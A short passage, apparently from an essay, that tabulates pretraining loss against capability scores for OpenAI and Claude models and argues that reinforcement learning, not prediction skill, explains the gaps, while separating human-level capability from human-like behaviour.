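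| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Of the four OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, yet o3 scored 12 points higher on capability. The three Claude models were equally good at prediction but differed by more than ten points in capability. Kaplan attributes such gaps to reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects. In reinforcement learning, a model can practise on a problem with a checkable answer even if no one has recorded a person solving it.

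The Ingenia Theorem concerns finding a program that behaves as people do, given samples of their behavior. A model that learned to prove theorems by having its attempts checked wasn't solving that problem, so its success can't show that the problem is feasible. The Ingenia Theorem also gives no reason to expect such a model to fail. Van Rooij and colleagues extended their conclusion from human-like systems to human-level ones, but the extended conclusion has turned out to be wrong for mathematics and much of programming.

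Whether anyone has reproduced human behaviour is a separate question that needs different tests. Benchmarks usually mark answers right or wrong. A test of human likeness would have to compare a model's mistakes, hesitations and changes of mind with people's, as Dentella's and Bowers's experiments began to do. Companies have little reason to aim for a high score on such a test, since few customers want an assistant with human limitations such as forgetfulness.
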